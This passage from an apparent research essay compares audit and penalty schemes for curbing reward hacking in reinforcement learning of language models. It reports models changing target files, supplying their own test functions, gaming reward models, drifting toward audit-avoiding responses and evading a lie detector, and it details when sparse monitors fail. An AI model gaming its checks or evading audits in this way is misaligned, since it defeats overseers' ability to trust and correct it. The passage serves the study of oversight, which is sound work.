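in the upper tail. If one prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the forecast is that one in a million will score above 6. The forecast is too low if deployment contains a rare, more dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacked. On real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

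They therefore trained the model itself to make the forecast accurate. At each step, they split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. With this training, the model could become predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method uses the gradient of a prompt's score only when following it would lower that score.

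In one test, a language model had to keep a password secret. The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimized the risk of a leak. Both made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. In a navigation game with rare traps, the new training cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training that only maximized reward. However, calibrating the forecast afterward improved it more with the new training.

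To apply this method to the debater, the trainer would need a graded score for each question, such as the probability of a flawed answer. Training also requires scores on question sets large enough to contain the rare kinds, so the method is most useful when the trainer will later need many forecasts from small tests.

### Reusing old violations

A trainer can also replay penalties that have already occurred. With p = 0.001 and 10% cheating, a penalty of 2,000 occurs about once every 20 batches. If the trainer replays each one in 200 successive batches at 1/200 of its size, every batch contains about ten penalties of 10, as in the first setting. Gradient clipping and Adam weaken these much less than a single penalty of 2,000. But replay adds no new evidence, and cheating can still grow before the first penalty occurs.

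Stored transcripts also go out of date as the policy changes. To keep the average update correct, the trainer must weight each transcript by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the debater wrote it. If the argument is now ten times less likely, a replayed penalty of 10 counts as 1. With PPO's clip, the penalty has no effect once the argument is more than 20% less likely. It affects training again if the debater starts to favor the argument again, so replay offers some protection against forgetting.

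Replaying an old question and sampling a new answer avoids stale transcripts, but the old questions may no longer reveal the remaining failures. Uesato and colleagues tried restarting the humanoid from positions that had caused falls during training. They needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure this way, compared with 33 using the predictor. One of the five agents did not fall from any of the old positions, although it could still fall from others.

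Lipton and colleagues found that replaying stored catastrophes more often did not stop their agents from repeating them. Their solution, *intrinsic fear*, was to train a second network, F, to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a few steps. F learned from equal numbers of stored dangerous and safe states, so it did not forget rare dangers. The target for the value of an action became

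r + max Q(s′) − λ · F(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, max Q(s′) the value of the best action there, and λ the strength of the fear.

In a simple game about climbing a hill without falling off, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept falling periodically. Results on Atari games were less uniform. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more than the ordinary agent but lost lives about as often. Some runs of a pole-balancing task also failed because F detected danger only five steps ahead, too late for the agent to recover.

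A similar network could penalize flawed arguments that no auditor read. However, Lipton and colleagues' agents observed every catastrophe, while auditing 2% of rollouts leaves 98% of flawed arguments undetected. If the trainer stored those as safe, the network would learn that most flawed arguments are harmless. It should therefore learn only from audited transcripts, which leaves it with few examples.

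### When oversampling fails

All these methods need a person or program to recognize a failure when it occurs. If auditors can't see that an obfuscated argument is wrong, a search for flaws will treat it as a success, however many such arguments it generates. A search also can't oversample a kind of flaw it never produces.

Importance weights can bring back the extreme penalties they were meant to remove. Suppose a proposal distribution concentrates on arithmetic errors and draws misleading quotations at a hundredth of their natural rate. A penalty of 2,000 for a misleading quotation then gets a weight of 100 and counts as 200,000. Drawing a fifth of the samples from the original policy, and calculating each weight against the whole mixture, caps every weight at 5. This safeguard did not improve the estimates in Corso and colleagues' pendulum tests, where the original distribution almost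 never produced a failure.

Causing failures on purpose can also be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum chose forecasting partly because severe failures could do harm even during an evaluation. RePULSe's second model is in effect trained to be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it. A flawed argument does little harm if only an auditor reads it, but an agent that can delete files or send payments needs to run in a simulated environment before anyone makes its failures more frequent.

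## Do frequent mild penalties work better than rare severe ones?

Becker's argument treats frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones as equivalent if the expected penalty is the same. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for strategic agents, where raising the penalty allows proportionally fewer audits without changing the equilibria. When Wang and colleagues tested the equivalence on a language model, frequent audits with mild penalties did better than rare audits with severe ones.

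### The direct test

The policy and its reward model both started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The policy could learn to please the reward model without writing better answers. To measure real quality, Wang and colleagues used a "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models. They call the amount by which the ordinary score exceeds the gold score *rent*. An unaudited response earned its ordinary score, and an audited one earned

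gold score − F · max(0, rent − tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent before reinforcement learning. Suppose a response has an ordinary score of 2 and a gold score of 1, and the tolerance is 0.5. An audit then cuts its reward from 2 to −1.5 if F is 5, and to −24 if F is 50.

They compared three audit rates, adjusting F so that p·F was always 1. Each run lasted 600 updates. Two models from an unrelated family then judged the trained policy's answers to 300 prompts against those of the policy before reinforcement learning. The table gives the trained policy's win rate, averaged over two or three runs, and the *capture index*,

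1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in ordinary score).

The index is 0 if the gold score rose as much as the ordinary score and 1 if it did not rise at all.

| Scheme | Audit probability | F | Audits during training | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 0 | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe | 0.02 | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
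| Frequent, mild | 0.2 | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 0.05 | 0 | 15,400 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Gold score for every response | 1 | 0 | 307,200 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three schemes with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided to count an interval entirely above zero as evidence for frequent audits, and one within 0.03 of zero as evidence for Becker.

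Nearly all of the improvement came between 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and raised the win rate by only 0.005. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.0010 in the rare scheme, 0.0028 in the intermediate one and 0.0008 in the frequent one. A trainer who pays for each audit would therefore choose the intermediate scheme.

The rare, severe fines deterred rent-seeking, halving the capture index to about the same level as under the intermediate scheme. But the gold score rose only from 1.67 to 1.72, so the policy mostly gave up undeserved reward without writing much better answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to noise from a few very large fines.

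### What else changed with the audit rate

More frequent audits also give the policy more accurate rewards, which could improve its answers even without fines. The scheme with audits but no fines, included to check this, raised the win rate by 0.014. The same audit rate with fines raised it by 0.043, so the fines seem to account for about two-thirds of the gain at the 5% audit rate.

The experiment included no such check at 20%, where the reward is accurate four times as often. Giving every response its gold score, without fines, produced a higher win rate than any scheme with fines. If the benefit of accuracy grew linearly from 5% to 100%, audits without fines would reach a win rate of about 0.692 at 20%, which would account for over half of the gain observed there. If the benefit leveled off at high rates, which seems more likely, the fines would account for even less of the gain.

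There is a second complication in the reward formula. Averaged over possible audits, a response earns

gold score + (1 − p) · rent − p·F · max(0, rent − tolerance).

With p·F at 1, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance changes this average by −p, which is −0.2 under the frequent audits and −0.02 under the rare ones. Even a learner that responded perfectly to averages would therefore have ten times as much incentive to avoid excess rent under the frequent audits. The debater's three settings largely avoid this imbalance because their expected penalty is twice the amount needed to offset the gain from cheating.

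The result is still useful to a trainer choosing an audit rate, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from how the training algorithm handles rare penalties.

### A second comparison at equal expected penalties

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* includes a comparison where the averages match exactly. A 3-billion-parameter model had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, but it could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. A passing answer received a reward of 1.2, and an ordinary failure received 0.2.

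In one scheme, auditors checked every passing answer and gave those that cheated a reward of −0.8. In another, they checked a random 28% of passing answers and gave those they caught cheating −5.94, so cheating still earned −0.8 on average. The second scheme ran without group normalization, which would have distorted the larger penalty.

Both schemes nearly eliminated cheating. But in three pairs of runs, the model with rarer and larger penalties was 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems. The model with full audits used group normalization, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because removing normalization from a third scheme slightly improved accuracy in the two runs that tested it. When the researchers added group normalization to the 28% scheme, 19% of answers were still cheats at the end of training.

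In both studies, the rarer and larger penalties reduced the bad behavior but produced a worse model than the more frequent ones. Noise in the updates is a plausible cause in both cases.

### Which answers to audit

The main experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tests how to allocate a fixed audit budget. A 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems and could cheat by supplying its own test function for the grader to run. A passing answer earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. About a quarter of answers were cheats at the start, and the budget allowed auditing a third of all passing answers.

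Random audits failed to stop cheating. Without audits, 53% of answers were cheats after 40 updates. The share was 46% to 56% when individual answers were audited at random, and 36% to 52% when whole groups of answers were. The successful scheme also audited whole groups, but started with those that had the fewest passing answers. It reduced cheating to below 0.2% in all three runs and used about half as many audits, because the audit budget shrank as cheating declined.

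Group normalization explains why the order matters. In a group of 16 answers with k passes, an undetected cheat has an advantage of

√(15 · (16 − k) / (16k)).

Training reinforces the cheat with a strength of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes and 0.56 if 12 answers pass. The reinforcement is therefore strongest when few other answers pass, so an audit prevents the most damage in those cases.

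A trainer can use the same reasoning to test an audit scheme before training. The researchers added up the advantages that cheats would receive at the start of training, after allowing for audits, and predicted that training would suppress cheating if the total was negative. Their predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction in advance.

Wang and colleagues found much less benefit from targeting. They audited a response when two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set threshold. This reached a win rate of 0.731, but they audited 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%, because the policy drifted toward responses on which the two models disagreed. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.0026 per thousand audits, compared with 0.0028 for random audits of 5% of responses. Slightly more responses than expected also fell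 just below the threshold, which may mean the policy was learning to avoid audits.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Their scheme looked for suspicious responses, while the low-pass scheme looked for groups where a cheat would most influence the update. They also trained without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a cheat's influence depended less on its group. Finally, rent varies by degree, whereas the programming cheat tended either to spread through most answers or to die out, so a small difference in the early updates could decide which happened.

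### When a larger penalty cannot replace audits

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* also tested smaller audit budgets. Low-pass auditing still worked when it covered 20% of passing answers, but at 10%, more than 40% of answers were still cheats. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% budget helped only temporarily. Cheating fell to 2.0% after about 18 updates, rose to 10.2% by the end of the run, and reached 44.9% within ten updates when training resumed with a fresh optimizer.

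At the 10% audit rate, cheating fell to 0.04% in a single run when the researchers multiplied the effect of each audit by 3.1 after normalization instead of before it. Higher severity could therefore make up for fewer audits, but only when the extra severity reached the update.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses audits without fines. The method uses the audited answers to estimate which direction of change in the policy makes cheating more likely. It removes any part of that direction that would raise or lower the ordinary reward, then pushes the policy the opposite way.

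One experiment used a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The automatic check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. Under ordinary GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the new method, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. These averages over five runs suggest that partial audits can be nearly as good as full ones when the trainer uses the information well.

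Moya and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee to reduce cheating without harming correct answers unless it uses audits or some other information about correctness. Their method may not transfer easily. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested an adapted version with 28% audits on the arithmetic task, and cheating rose to 65%. The original version had made the same model collapse within one update.

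### How large a penalty needs to be

Other experiments hold detection roughly constant and vary only the penalty. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with prompts that permitted shortcuts. A monitor gave every attempt a score between 0 and 1 for signs of cheating, and the reward was

(1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ · (monitor score).

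The next table covers the first 120 updates. Honest passes are a percentage of all attempts.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, a cheat that the monitor recognizes with certainty still earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0, so the penalty had almost no effect. At λ = 1 both earn 0, and the result depended on how long training lasted. Cheating fell to zero in six runs of 360 updates. Raising the penalty above λ = 1 made little difference. In a similar setting, cheats made up 85% of passing solutions without a penalty, 2.4% at λ = 2, and 4.7% at λ = 10.

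*Audit Where Hacks Pay* found a similar threshold in its programming experiment. A caught cheat had to receive a lower reward than an honest failure, but not a much lower one. When a caught cheat received 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure, 46% of answers were still cheats, even when the audits targeted groups with few passes. A reward of −2.5 eliminated cheating, and so did −0.25 in one run.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct program, with ten runs per setting, and varied how readily the monitor flagged an answer. Light penalties and monitors that flagged few answers did not reduce cheating. Fewer runs ended in cheating as penalties made up more of the early reward, with a correlation of −0.65.

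The heaviest penalty, at twice the task reward, scaled with the monitor's suspicion. In 40% of runs with this penalty, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote trivial or empty programs. The monitor rated most answers at least somewhat suspicious, so honest attempts lost reward too, and the average penalty nearly equaled the reward for a correct program. Wong and colleagues saw such collapses in only 12 of their 670 runs.

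### People who learn from experience

People show a similar pattern when they learn about enforcement from experience. In *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment in reducing violation behaviors* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021), participants had repeated opportunities to break a rule for money. When the expected fine was the same, frequent inspections with small fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with large ones. Someone who breaks a rule 30 times with a 2% chance of inspection each time has a 55% chance of never paying a fine, and so may learn that violations are safe. A policy-gradient learner can likewise learn that an action is safe because it has not yet encountered the rare penalty.

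### One audit in a thousand

The lowest audit rate in any of these language-model experiments is 2%. At 0.1%, a full run in Wang and colleagues' setup would include only about 300 audits. If 10% of responses exceeded the tolerance, as they did before reinforcement learning, about 30 of those audits would lead to a fine. F would have to be 1,000 to keep the expected fine the same.

Extending their fitted line to an audit rate of 0.1% gives a win rate of about 0.63, lower than with no audits. This could be a real effect, since very large fines add noise to training. But the line was fitted to three audit rates between 2% and 20%, and most of its slope comes from the difference between two of them, so it is a poor guide to a rate 20 times lower than the lowest one tested.

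For GRPO, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* proves a limit on how much random audits of individual answers can change the average push toward cheating after normalization. In a group with four cheating answers and four failed ones, auditing one answer in a thousand changes that push by less than 1%, however large the penalty.

Applying the extra severity after normalization removes this limit but adds noise. If auditors check each group with probability q and the trainer divides the correction by q, the average update is the same as with full audits. The variance of the correction is (1 − q)/q times its squared size under full audits. That factor is 2.6 at an audit rate of 28%, 9 at 10% and 999 at 0.1%. Even at 28%, this method's accuracy on the arithmetic task was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of low-pass auditing. Oversampling would reduce the noise, but with random audits it would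 require more audits.

Frequent audits therefore probably keep their advantage at lower rates, and the advantage may well grow, though nobody has measured by how much. The results may also not hold for larger models, since none of those tested had more than 14 billion parameters and most had fewer than 5 billion. A larger model might generalize from one caught flaw to many related ones, and would then need fewer penalties. It might also be better at finding flaws that auditors reliably miss, as the policies trained against Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did, and more frequent audits would not help with those.
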